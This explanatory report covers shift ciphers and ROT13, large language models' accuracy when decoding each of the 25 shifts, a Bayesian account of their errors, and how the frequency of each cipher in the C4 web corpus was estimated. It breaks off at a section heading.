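# Language models' accuracy on different shift ciphers and the frequency of ROT13 on the web

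## Shift ciphers, ROT13 and what the tests ask of a model

A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, wrapping round from z to a. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 such ciphers, since a shift of 26 leaves every letter unchanged. The best known are ROT13, short for "rotate by 13", and the Caesar cipher, which has a shift of 3. In this report, rot-k means the cipher with a shift of k, so ROT13 is rot-13 and the Caesar cipher is rot-3.

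These ciphers are easy to learn and offer no real secrecy. They became interesting as a test of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because of an odd result in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded at least half of the test messages correctly at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% at any other shift. Those three are also the most common shifts on the web, and the usual explanation is that the model's training data contained far more examples of them.

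### The arithmetic

Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. Let p be the number of a letter in the plain message, c the number of the letter that replaces it, and k the shift. Encoding is then

c = (p + k) mod 26

and decoding is

p = (c − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The remainder takes care of the wrapping. The letter t, for instance, is number 19. A shift of 13 gives 32, the remainder is 6, and letter 6 is g. Going back, 6 − 13 is −7, and adding 26 gives 19, which is t again. Spaces and punctuation stay as they are.

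Here is the word "the" under six shifts, with the forward shift that would turn each result back into "the":

| Shift (k) | "the" becomes | Forward shift that undoes it (26 − k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uif | 25 |
| 2 | vjg | 24 |
| 3 | wkh | 23 |
| 7 | aol | 19 |
| 12 | ftq | 14 |
| 13 | gur | 13 |

The last column works because going back k places ends at the same letter as going forward 26 − k places, so decoding rot-k is the same as encoding with rot-(26 − k). When k is 13, the two shifts are equal, so rot-13 is its own inverse, and applying it twice returns the original text. No other shift from 1 to 25 has this property.

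Programmers have written the encoding formula in much the same way for forty years. Spafford (1984), in *Rot N program source*, reposted a short C program that adds the shift to the letter's number and takes the remainder after dividing by 26. The user can choose any shift, and the default is 13. Bishop (2024), in *caesar-enc.c*, a program for a course at the University of California, Davis, uses the same formula with the shift set to 3. In both programs, switching to another shift cipher only requires changing one number. In a comment, Bishop warns students never to make the shift negative, because in C the remainder of a negative number is itself negative, and a shift of −3 would push a, b and c out of the alphabet. To decode, students have to enter 23 instead.

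### Where shifted text comes from

Rot-3 has the longest history. Suetonius reported in *The Life of Julius Caesar* that Caesar used a cipher for confidential matters in letters to Cicero and close friends. To read it, he explained, one must substitute D, the fourth letter, for A, and so on with the other letters. *Chapter 1 Quotes*, a collection of historical passages about ciphers on a Western Connecticut State University site, includes a similar passage about Caesar's successor, Augustus, who wrote b for a and c for b, but aa for z. This is a shift of 1 that doesn't wrap from z back to a.

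Rot-1 is the smallest shift, so it is the natural one for showing a beginner what a shift cipher is. That probably explains its popularity today more than Augustus's use of it does. CS50's *Caesar*, a programming exercise from Harvard's introductory computer science course, starts by turning HELLO into IFMMP. The 2021 version has three worked examples, one with a shift of 1 and two with a shift of 13.

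Rot-13 came from Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that began in 1980. One group, net.jokes, had a problem with offensive jokes. Many of its readers used machines owned by large institutions, which paid for the network and could stop paying. Jerry Schwarz, who wrote a guide to manners for new users, advised them to encrypt any joke that might offend. Schwarz (1982), in an early *Emily Post for Usenet* posted on Christmas Eve, named no cipher and suggested that newcomers learn a technique by decoding encrypted jokes already in the group. Schwarz (1983), in a revision of *Emily Post for Usenet* dated 1 November, named "rot13" as the common scheme and described it as a displacement of 13 positions. Rot-13 may already have been in use in 1982, but it was the standard by November 1983.

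People soon began using software to rotate text. Spafford reposted the program in January 1984 because people kept asking for one. *Saving rotated jokes unrotated* (Bedard, 1985) describes a common posting program that, by May 1985, prompted anyone sending a joke to say whether it could offend, and could rotate the text itself. It did this only for net.jokes.

Any shift would have hidden the punchline, but with a shift of 13 the same code both encodes and decodes. FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, notes this advantage in its *rot13* entry, which it took from the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang. The entry compares rot-13 to a sealed wrapper that the reader has to choose to open, and says it is used to hide spoilers as well as offensive text. "The butler did it!" becomes "Gur ohgyre qvq vg!". People kept using it for spoilers after the joke groups died out. McCoy and colleagues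 mention puzzle forums whose members write hints in rot-13 so that nobody who wants to solve the puzzle alone reads one by accident. Everybody on such a forum knows the shift, and people post whole messages in the cipher without explanation.

### How a model comes across the cipher

A language model learns from its pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. The model's settings start out random. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the settings slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. If the model learns to decode rot-13, it does so without explicit lessons, because decoding helps it predict some passages, such as a forum post in which the plain text follows the scrambled text. McCoy and colleagues describe arithmetic in the same terms,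 since being able to add helps a model predict what follows "17 + 34 =".

The "words" in this account are tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. The cipher's formula works on letters, but the model's input is tokens. A common word like "beginning" usually has its own token, while its rot-13 form, "ortvaavat", is usually split into several fragments. McCoy and colleagues gave the models a spelling test and found that all of them had robust knowledge of how their tokens are spelled. Tokenization may still make ciphers harder, but the models' failures aren't simply due to not knowing the spelling.

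### Decoding, cracking and encoding

"Can the model do shift ciphers?" can mean at least three different things, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The main experiments test decoding when the shift is given. The prompt contains the scrambled message, an instruction to move each letter back a set number of positions in the alphabet (such as 12), and an example, so the model only has to carry out the procedure described.

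When the shift is unknown, the decoder must first work out the shift, k, either by trying all 25 shifts until one gives readable text or by looking for patterns. The Unix program caesar, which King and Eldridge (1989) date to September 1982 in *caesar.c*, handles decoding with or without a known shift. According to OpenBSD's manual page, *CAESAR(6)*, the program applies the shift if the user types it in. Otherwise, it estimates the shift from the letter frequencies of English, in which e makes up about 13% of letters, t 10.5% and a 8.1%. A language model can fail at this second version of the task by guessing the wrong shift or by guessing correctly and then decoding badly, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these errors.

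Encoding turns plain English into scrambled text. By the formulas it is no harder than decoding, and for rot-13 the two mappings are identical. But a language model has more help when it decodes, because the right answer is usually a sensible sentence, and a model that has worked out half the words can often guess the rest. It can't do this when encoding, because the output doesn't resemble ordinary prose. Accuracy in one direction is therefore little guide to accuracy in the other. In tests by McCoy and colleagues using ordinary, high-probability sentences, GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly but encoded only 21%.

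Decoding accuracy in all these tests is the share of messages for which the whole decoded text is exactly right, so one wrong letter counts the same as gibberish. If a model gets each letter right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will decode a 42-letter message perfectly about 43% of the time. At 95% per letter, the figure drops to about 12%. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a large gap in decoding accuracy between two shifts need not mean an equally large gap in per-letter accuracy.

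### Asking for the answer, or for the working

The prompting method also affects the results. Under direct prompting, the model has to give the decoded message immediately, without showing any working. McCoy and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments because it was the quickest to run and they were comparing shifts rather than looking for the best score a model could reach.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example in which the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" is encoded in two ways. In rot-13 it begins "Jryy, vg jnf abg", and GPT-4 decoded it perfectly. In rot-12 it begins "Iqxx, uf ime zaf", and GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This is a fluent English sentence with the right number of words, but only "not" is correct and in the right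 place. A person who miscounted by a letter or two would end up with misspelled nonsense, and would probably notice.

Step-by-step prompting, also called chain of thought, means telling a model to write out its working before it answers. For a shift cipher, the model works letter by letter. To decode "gur" with a shift of 13, it writes that g goes back to t, u to h and r to e, and then gives "the". This helps because a model produces text one token at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next token. Without written working, it has to do all the shifting for a word internally before it outputs the word. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its working, accuracy rose substantially, though it was still higher on common shifts than on rare ones.

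An even easier way is to let the model write and run a program like Spafford's. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better. They left such versions out of the tests because they wanted to measure what the model itself had learned about shifting letters, and a correct answer from a program would instead show that the model can write a few lines of Python.

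The formulas work the same way for every shift. A person who decodes rot-13 by counting back thirteen letters can decode rot-7 by counting back seven, which is faster. As McCoy and colleagues point out, anyone who saw a person decode one rot-13 message would therefore expect that person to manage the other shifts too, but this expectation is badly wrong for GPT-4.

A person might also be able to read rot-13 but not other shifts. Somebody who spent years on Usenet might remember that "gur" is "the" and that n stands for a, and could read rot-13 without counting. That knowledge would be useless for "aol", which is "the" shifted by seven letters. A correct rot-13 answer looks the same whether the reader counted or remembered, so only a test with a different shift can distinguish the two. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same messages, so their data don't show how large the human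 gap between rot-13 and other shifts would be. They suspect that it would be smaller than the models' gap, because people can hold a procedure in mind and apply it deliberately to a shift they have never used.

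## Five models tested on all 25 shifts

Testing different shifts helps show whether a model can decode by counting letters or has only memorized one cipher. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5, on all 25 shifts. In 2024 they added one model each from Anthropic, Meta and Google. All five models are now several generations old, so their scores don't reflect what current models can do, but they are still the main evidence for the frequency explanation.

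### The messages and the prompt

The messages came from Global Voices, an online news service whose license lets others reuse its articles. On June 16, 2023, McCoy and colleagues downloaded the 50 newest articles, all from the previous two weeks, so the sentences were unlikely to be in the models' training data. To find sentences without surprising words, they used GPT-2, a much older and smaller OpenAI model, to score how predictable each token was from the text before it. They ranked the sentences by their least predictable token, most predictable first, and kept the first 100 that had no grammatical errors, unusual names, or mention of violence, death or sex. One of them is "Well, if they don't come, so be it." The sentences average 99 characters, including spaces and punctuation.

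The test used 100 sentences, each encoded with all 25 shifts, which made 2,500 messages per model. Because every shift used the same sentences, a low score on rot-7 can't be due to harder sentences.

The prompt for rot-13 first explains that the cipher moves each letter 13 positions forward in the alphabet. It then shows "Fgnl urer!" next to its translation, "Stay here!", gives the message to decode, and ends with a label after which the model is supposed to write the original text. For other shifts, the number and the encoded text change. The example is meant to show that capitalization and punctuation don't change, but it also reveals how seven letters are encoded (s, t, a, y, h, e and r), and these make up about half of ordinary English text. A model could therefore decode about half the letters by copying from the example, without using the rule, whatever the shift.

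The models had to answer directly, without writing out any working. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and the researchers set it to 0 so that the model always picked the most probable one. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original message exactly, apart from any quotation marks around it. With 100 messages per shift, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a score near 50% and between 1 and 2 points for a score near 2%.

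### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | 51% |
| Each of the other 21 | 0% | under 3% |

GPT-3.5 decoded about a fifth of the rot-13 messages and none of the others. GPT-4 could handle three of the ciphers, but its accuracy dropped sharply at the neighboring shifts on both sides of each.

The amount of counting doesn't explain this pattern. If it did, accuracy should drop steadily as the shift grows, and accuracy on rot-2 should be between that on rot-1 and rot-3. Instead, GPT-4 got 2 of the 100 rot-2 messages right. Counting in the shorter direction doesn't explain the pattern either, because decoding rot-25 by moving each letter one place forward takes as little work as decoding rot-1, and GPT-4 scored under 3% there too.

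The three peaks are at the three shifts that McCoy and colleagues found to be the most common in a large sample of web text. Three shifts chosen at random would have a 1 in 2,300 chance of matching those. But GPT-4 was less accurate on rot-13 than on the other two, even though rot-13 is by far the most common of the three in that sample. The only explanation the researchers could suggest was that GPT-4's training data might contain a different mix of documents.

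GPT-4 also did far worse on rot-10 than on rot-13 when measured by edit distance, which, unlike exact-match scoring, separates near misses from complete failures. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. GPT-4's rot-13 answers were on average 3.4 edits away from the correct text, and its rot-10 answers were 68.4 edits away. The sentences were about 99 characters long, so an unrelated English sentence wouldn't be much further off than the rot-10 answers.

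### The statistical test

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether some side effect of the encoding, such as the way the scrambled text breaks into tokens, could account for the difference. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the model got a message right. The factors were the shift (2 or 13), the number of characters in the message, the number of tokens in the scrambled text and in the answer, and the log probability that GPT-2 assigned to each of those two texts.

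Most of these controls could explain little of the difference between the shifts, because the answers are the same sentences under both. The scrambled text can differ, however, and one cipher might produce strings that the tokenizer cuts into more pieces or that are less probable under a language model. With those differences held constant, the shift still had a significant effect (p < 10⁻⁷ for GPT-4 and p < 0.01 for GPT-3.5). The shift was also nearly uncorrelated with the controls, so the regression could separate their effects. GPT-3.5 had no correct rot-2 answers, and an ordinary logistic regression would estimate an infinitely large effect from such data. The regression therefore included a weak assumption that very large effects are unlikely.

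The regression shows that rot-13 was easier than rot-2 for reasons other than length, tokenization and text probability, but it can't show that frequency is the reason, because frequency isn't one of its variables. Any other property that 13 has and 2 lacks would have produced the same p-values. The scores on all 25 shifts are better evidence than the regression about whether frequency is the reason.

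The version that McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* uses rot-12 instead of rot-2 as the rare cipher. Rot-12 is a closer match for rot-13 because decoding it takes almost the same amount of counting, though rot-2 makes a more striking contrast because most people would find it easier than rot-13. The comparison came out the same way, with p < 0.01 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, one of the models added that year.

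### Three more models

The journal received the paper from McCoy and colleagues in December 2023 and accepted it the following August. Claude 3 and Llama 3 came out between those dates, after the researchers had published their prediction, so the new results test it more fairly than the original ones. McCoy and colleagues had warned in the preprint that their findings might not carry over identically to other models.

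They partly carried over. The versions tested were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Model | Decoding across the 25 shifts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21% on rot-13, zero on the rest |
| GPT-4 | High on 1, 3 and 13, under 3% on the rest |
| Claude 3 | Good on some rare shifts as well, with a peak at 13 |
| Llama 3 | Near zero, with a small peak at 13 |
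| Gemini 1.0 | Near zero, with no peak |

Because Claude 3 succeeded on some rare shifts, McCoy and colleagues concluded that it probably had a more general way of decoding than the other models. Its accuracy still rose at 13, and the difference between rot-13 and rot-12 was statistically significant.

Gemini 1.0 failed at everything, so its results can't show whether some shifts are harder for it than others. The researchers stopped testing two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, after preliminary tests for the same reason, as both scored 0% on most of the tasks in the study. Llama 3 scored so low that the researchers left it out of the significance test. In practice, the comparison across shifts rests on three models, two of which are successive products of one company.

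### Similar training text, different curves

All of these companies trained their models largely on text from the web, and rot-13 is very likely more common than rot-12 in each of their training sets. Yet the five curves are not even roughly alike, as they should be if a shift's frequency determined a model's accuracy on it. Frequency can at best explain where a model's peaks are. Something else must determine how high the peaks are and how low accuracy falls between them.

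Model size is one possible explanation. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, accuracy rose from 21% to 51% on rot-13, from 0% to 82% on rot-1, and from 0% to 76% on rot-3. This would make sense if a model needs a certain number of examples before it can use a cipher, and if larger models need fewer. Rot-13 would then have been the only shift common enough for GPT-3.5 to learn, while GPT-4 could also learn the next two most common, rot-1 and rot-3. A still better model would add the next most common shifts. This idea is speculative, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored higher on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13.

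Claude 3's accuracy curve has at least two possible explanations. Training might have produced a rough general procedure that works for many shifts, with extra familiarity with rot-13 raising accuracy further at that shift. Or the training data might have contained more examples of the rarer ciphers, in which case Claude 3's accuracy would depend on how often each cipher appeared in the data, as GPT-4's does. Anthropic hasn't published the data, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

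The models also differ in their instruction tuning, a phase after pretraining in which companies train chat models to follow requests in the way people prefer. McCoy and colleagues left this phase out of their analysis, reasoning that pretraining is much longer and so probably matters more. That is a reasonable place to start, but it means nobody knows how much of the difference between, say, Claude 3 and Llama 3 comes from instruction tuning.

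### Decoding as a guess about the sentence

Frequency alone doesn't explain why the wrong answers are such good English. For this McCoy and colleagues offer a Bayesian account, which treats decoding as a guess about which sentence lies behind the scrambled text. Call the scrambled text the input and a candidate sentence the output. The model should choose the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

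P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The last term, P(input), is the same for every candidate sentence, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. The prior, P(output), is how probable the sentence is in English, regardless of the scrambled text. The likelihood, P(input | output), is how probable it is that encoding the sentence would produce the scrambled text.

With a shift cipher, the likelihood is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other sentence, so a wrong sentence is ruled out however plausible it is. The prior therefore has no effect on a decoder that knows the cipher perfectly, which can decode a string of nonsense as easily as a news report.

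A language model doesn't know the cipher perfectly. It has learned from examples, and its likelihoods are estimates, so some wrong sentences get a little more than zero. Once that happens, the prior has a say. For two candidates A and B,

P(A | input) / P(B | input) = [P(input | A) / P(input | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose a model has to decode a rot-13 sentence about names that people "chanted" for security reasons. In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", one letter apart. Suppose also, with numbers made up for illustration, that "changed" is 200 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence. A model whose knowledge of rot-13 favors "chanted" by 1,000 to 1 will favor it by 5 to 1 overall and decode the word correctly. If its knowledge of the cipher favors "chanted" by only 50 to 1, it will favor "changed" by 4 to 1 overall. The second model's knowledge of the cipher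 also favors the right word, but too weakly to outweigh the higher probability of "changed" in that sentence.

A model that has seen many examples of a shift can estimate the likelihood precisely. Its estimates are less precise for rare shifts, so the prior determines its output more often. In the extreme case, the likelihood is nearly the same for every candidate, and the model will produce whichever is most probable as English.

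McCoy and colleagues describe the problem that a model has to solve and the kinds of mistakes to expect from anything that solves it imperfectly. They don't claim that a model contains separate parts for the prior and the likelihood, or that it multiplies them. Similar effects should therefore appear in any system that learned from examples and modeled the probability of text, not only in those that predict the next word.

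The weakest step is inferring "poor knowledge of rot-12" from "few examples of rot-12". It holds only if practice with rot-13 doesn't help with rot-12. A learner that had found the general formula, with the shift as a variable, would learn something about every shift from every example, and its estimates for rot-12 would be as precise as those for rot-13. McCoy and colleagues expect neural networks to be bad at this because, in their view, networks usually handle new inputs to a familiar task, but transferring a skill to a new task takes a higher-order kind of generalization. GPT-4's curve looks like that of a system that learned three ciphers separately. Claude 3's curve suggests that what it learned about some shifts helped it with others, unless its data simply contained more examples.

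### What the wrong answers look like

McCoy and colleagues found that errors on familiar ciphers were small and tended toward more ordinary English, while errors on unfamiliar ciphers drifted away from the message altogether. Both patterns are what we would expect if the account is right.

For the familiar case, rot-13, they changed one word in each of their 100 sentences to a similar word that was grammatical but out of place, then encoded the sentences. The new word was never more than two edits from the old one. GPT-4 turned "chanted" back into "changed", "their owl" into "their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original wording more often than the altered wording, which was the correct answer, whether the researchers compared whole sentences or only the altered word. These errors are hard to explain as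 mistakes in shifting letters, which would produce misspellings at least as often as better English.

People might well make similar repairs when decoding the altered rot-13 sentences. The researchers expect so, citing a 2013 experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi in which readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. The models' repairs therefore support the Bayesian account but don't show that the models are unlike people.

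On rot-10, GPT-4 often produced a famous quotation instead of the correct message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, from "To be or not to be" through "the slings and arrows of outrageous fortune". It turned another sentence into a motivational saying about excellence and habit often attributed to Aristotle. McCoy and colleagues see this as the extreme case of their account, in which the likelihood is close to uniform and the model is in effect drawing sentences from its prior.

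That is nearly right, but some answers keep more of the message than it suggests. One rot-10 sentence began "She never regretted her passion for the artistic craft ...". GPT-4's answer began "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog ...". The part before the comma is the famous sentence that uses every letter of the alphabet, and the sheep are not part of it. Both sentences have nine words before the comma, and the first six words after it have the same lengths in both (3, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 letters).

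A rot-8 answer shows the same thing. The correct sentence was "But this time, there may also be another reason." GPT-4 gave "Say what you, think and then be silent." The comma after "you" makes no sense in English, but it is where the original has one, and six of the first seven words have the right length. Word lengths and commas can be seen in the scrambled text without decoding it. These are only two examples, and the researchers picked them for other reasons, but they suggest that GPT-4 was choosing probable English that fit the visible word lengths and punctuation. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood still carried information about these features but almost none about the letters.

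Rot-2 falls in between. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." Seven of the eleven words are right, and two of the four wrong ones begin with the right letter. GPT-4's accuracy is equally close to zero on rot-2 and rot-10, but in examples like this one it clearly decoded part of the rot-2 message.

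The same example is a small problem for the account, because "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", and a preference for probable English should have favored "decision". In two more rot-2 answers, GPT-4 introduced a "code breaker" and "the decryption of a cipher", although nothing in the originals was about codes. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the general probability of the output can't explain these answers, and attribute them to the prompt, which is about ciphers and decoding. The account can still explain them if the prior is the probability of a sentence given that prompt, which makes words about codes more likely. But the account is then harder to test, because GPT-2's score for a sentence on its own no longer measures the prior exactly.

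GPT-4's difficulty ratings did not help identify the hard shifts. In September 2023 the researchers gave the chat version of GPT-4 five rot-10 messages, and it got all of them wrong. After each one they asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. In one case, it had listed the first five letters one by one, getting four wrong, and then written a sentence whose first word didn't match its list.

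### From 51% to 13% on the same cipher

The errors show that the prior matters on rot-13, and McCoy and colleagues measured how much in a separate experiment. They kept the cipher fixed and varied how probable the correct answer was. The first set was the 100 news sentences. For the second, they used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and checked by hand that the sentences were still grammatical. For the third, they shuffled the words within each sentence of the second set, leaving only the first and last in place.

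| Set | Example | Average log probability of the answer | Average log probability of the scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −58.4 | −302.6 |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −86.3 | −304.5 |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −144.5 | −306.9 |

The log probabilities come from GPT-2, and a more negative number means a less probable text. The answers become much less probable from one set to the next, while the scrambled versions are about equally improbable across sets. The sets have the same average length and nearly the same number of tokens.

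GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages in the first set and 13% of those in the third. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell as the answers became less probable. The effect was statistically significant for both models (p < 10⁻⁴) after controlling for length, token counts and the probability of the scrambled text. In the 2024 tests, McCoy and colleagues also found a significant effect for Claude 3 and Llama 3. Gemini 1.0 decoded no messages correctly in any set.

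A program that applies the formula would score 100% on all three sets, so GPT-4 was not simply applying the formula, even on the best-known shift cipher. But that doesn't mean most of its success on rot-13 was guesswork. The messages contain about 80 letters each. If errors on different letters were independent, a score of 51% would mean about one wrong letter in 120, and a score of 13% about one in 40. Ordinary English may have helped GPT-4 fix just one or two letters per message, which is enough to decide whether a long sentence comes out perfect.

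A familiar cipher helped GPT-4 more than a guessable sentence did. It decoded 13% of the shuffled sentences in rot-13, where the context gives almost no help, but 2% of the ordinary news sentences in rot-2, where the context helps a lot.

### Harder, not impossible

McCoy and colleagues argue that rare shifts are harder for language models than common ones. They explicitly don't argue that models can't decode rare shifts, and a researcher would have to try the best prompts available to show that. Direct prompting is enough for their comparison because it treats rare and common shifts the same way.

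Later success on rare shifts therefore doesn't refute this. By March 2025, most leading models could read and write shift ciphers fluently at offsets such as 1, −1, 2 and 3, according to *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), an essay on a personal website. These offsets include rot-2 and rot-25 (equivalent to −1), and GPT-4 had failed on both. The essay still assumes that the models had seen these offsets in training.

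The comparative claim is harder to test than a claim of impossibility would be. McCoy and colleagues hold that the predicted gap in any setting supports their claim, even if a model gets everything right in another setting. Gemini 1.0 failed at all 25 shifts, so its results don't show which shifts are harder, and neither would perfect results on all 25. Evidence against the claim would have to come from a model that still makes many mistakes, and makes as many on rot-13 as on rot-12.

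## Counting shift ciphers in the C4 web corpus

Testing the frequency explanation requires knowing how many examples of each shift the model saw in training. OpenAI has never released the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so McCoy and colleagues counted examples in a public substitute, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Google researchers built C4 from an April 2019 crawl of the web. Its English version has more than 365 million documents, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

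*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses the same count in a regression on GPT-4's step-by-step answers, so any error in the count carries over to the paper's results.

### The search

Nobody has labeled the documents in C4 by task, so McCoy and colleagues searched for phrases that people use when they talk about shift ciphers. Ignoring capitalization, they looked for:

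- "shift cipher" and "Caesar cipher"
- "rot1" through "rot25", and the same names with a hyphen
- "the next letter in the alphabet", a common way to describe rot-1
- "the previous letter in the alphabet", which describes rot-25

The researchers went through the results for these 54 strings by hand, because many had nothing to do with shift ciphers. For example, there is a gene called ROT2, "rot-5" can mean a scheme for scrambling digits, and "the next letter in the alphabet" can come up in any discussion of the alphabet. The researchers don't mention that ROT18 usually means rot-13 for letters combined with rot-5 for digits, rather than a shift of 18.

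They sorted the remaining documents by shift and dropped any that didn't mention a specific one. Each document counted once, however many times it used the phrases. They didn't check whether documents contained enciphered text, because that would have made an already slow search longer.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check every example carefully in their corpus searches, so they may have missed or misclassified some. They also don't explain how they counted a page that discusses several shifts.

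### Two ratios

The preprint charts the counts for all 25 shifts, with rot-13 far ahead of rot-1 and rot-3. It also reports that rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12.

"Over 100 times" is best read as an order of magnitude, because the count for rot-12 could be very small. If rot-12 appears in C4 at all, rot-13 must appear in more than 100 documents, but rot-12 might appear in only a handful. If it appears in four, another crawl of the same size could easily have two or seven, and the ratio would be more than three times as high with two as with seven.

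### Why they didn't count enciphered text

A model learns to decode a cipher from examples, and a page can mention rot-13 without containing any text written in it. Searching for common words in their enciphered form, such as "gur" for "the" in rot-13, would be more direct. McCoy and colleagues tried this but gave up because too many of the strings had other meanings.

The researchers give the example of "stop", which becomes "rsno" under a shift of 25. In C4, "rsno" also appears as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. A dictionary wouldn't help remove such cases, because "rsno" isn't on most word lists. The researchers also couldn't just skip every enciphered word that looked like a real one, because they often couldn't tell in advance which strings would cause trouble.

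The most common word in English has the same problem at many shifts:

| Shift | "the" becomes | What else the string can mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | xli | 41 in Roman numerals |
| 7 | aol | The internet company AOL |
| 8 | bpm | Beats per minute |
| 11 | esp | Extrasensory perception |
| 13 | gur | Unrefined cane sugar, in South Asia |
| 19 | max | Maximum, or a first name |
| 22 | pda | A handheld computer |
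| 24 | rfc | Rugby football club |

A search for "the" in rot-7 would mostly find old email addresses.

McCoy and colleagues describe searching only for single words, but searching for pairs of words would probably work better. "Of the" becomes "vm aol" in rot-7 and "wn bpm" in rot-8, and neither seems likely to be written for another reason. This search would miss messages that don't contain the pair, but it would do so at every shift.

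### From mentions to examples

A little algebra shows what the count has to assume. Let M(k) be the number of C4 documents that the search counted for shift k, and let E(k) be the number of worked examples of that shift in a model's training data. The explanation is about E(k), but the search measured M(k). The two are related by

E(k) = M(k) × s(k) × x(k) × d(k)

where

- s(k) is the number of C4 documents that use or discuss the shift, for each one that the search counted
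- x(k) is the average number of worked examples in those documents
- d(k) is the number of worked examples in the model's training data, for each one in C4

This is true by definition. McCoy and colleagues assume that the texts their phrases found are representative of all texts that mention shift ciphers, that a shift's chance of being illustrated is proportional to its chance of being mentioned, and that C4 has a similar distribution of shifts to the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These assumptions amount to saying that s, x and d are each the same for every shift. If they hold, the three factors cancel when we compare two shifts, and the ratio of mentions equals the ratio of examples.

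The main conclusion can hold even if the assumptions are not exactly right. If each of the three factors made rot-13 look four times as common as it is relative to the rare shifts, the combined error would be a factor of 64. Correcting for it would still leave rot-13 ahead of rot-12 and about level with rot-2. Three errors that large, all in the same direction, are unlikely. The order of the three common shifts is less certain because the differences between them are smaller.

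### Are the phrases representative?

The search strings include "rot" names for every shift, but a plain-English phrase only for rot-1 and rot-25. None of the 54 strings would match a puzzle page that describes rot-2 by telling children to move each letter two places along the alphabet. The search therefore probably understates how common rot-2 is relative to rot-1, although the extra phrase didn't lift rot-25 into the top three. The search also misses "rot 13" with a space and the spelling "Caesar cypher", but these omissions probably introduce little bias.

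Requiring documents to mention a specific shift could lower the count for rot-3. Many writers use "Caesar cipher" to mean a shift of 3, so a page might show HELLO turning into KHOOR without giving the number. The researchers would have excluded such a page after finding it.

People who use rot-13 regularly often don't name it. Geocaching.com, a treasure-hunt site, has long printed its hints in rot-13 next to a key that pairs A with N, B with O and so on, so readers can decode a hint without knowing what the cipher is called. A model could learn from pages like this, but a search for cipher names would miss them.

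The researchers raise the same problem with a count of sorting phrases. C4 contains "in descending order" 31,378 times and "in ascending order" 21,562 times. But the researchers suspect that people often put numbers in ascending order without saying so, since that is the default, so the count can understate how often people do it.

### Do mentions track worked examples?

This is probably the weakest of the three assumptions. A page can mention rot-13 in a joke about bad encryption, or in a discussion of the PHP function str_rot13, without containing any enciphered sentences. Even a forum post with a hint in rot-13 usually leaves out the translation, since the point is to hide it, but a tutorial on the Caesar cipher often prints the plain text and the scrambled text together. The tutorial is likely to be more useful for training, because the model can use the scrambled text directly to predict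 the plain text. The count might therefore exaggerate how much training a model gets on rot-13.

Counting documents can also understate the amount of rot-13 text, because a forum thread with dozens of rot-13 messages counts as one document, the same as a page that mentions the cipher in passing.

The search may miss a large share of the examples of rare shifts. Tutorials on breaking the Caesar cipher often print a scrambled message under all 25 shifts so that readers can pick out the line that makes sense. Such a page includes an example of every rare shift but may not name any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search found 1,000 documents for rot-13 and 8 for rot-12, but missed 100 pages with these tables. Adding those pages to both counts would give 1,100 and 108, reducing the ratio from 125 to about 10.

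Rot-13 would still be much more common than rot-12 if the difference were tenfold. But the published ratios don't measure how much training the model had on each cipher, so they shouldn't be used that way in calculations.

### Does C4 resemble the training data?

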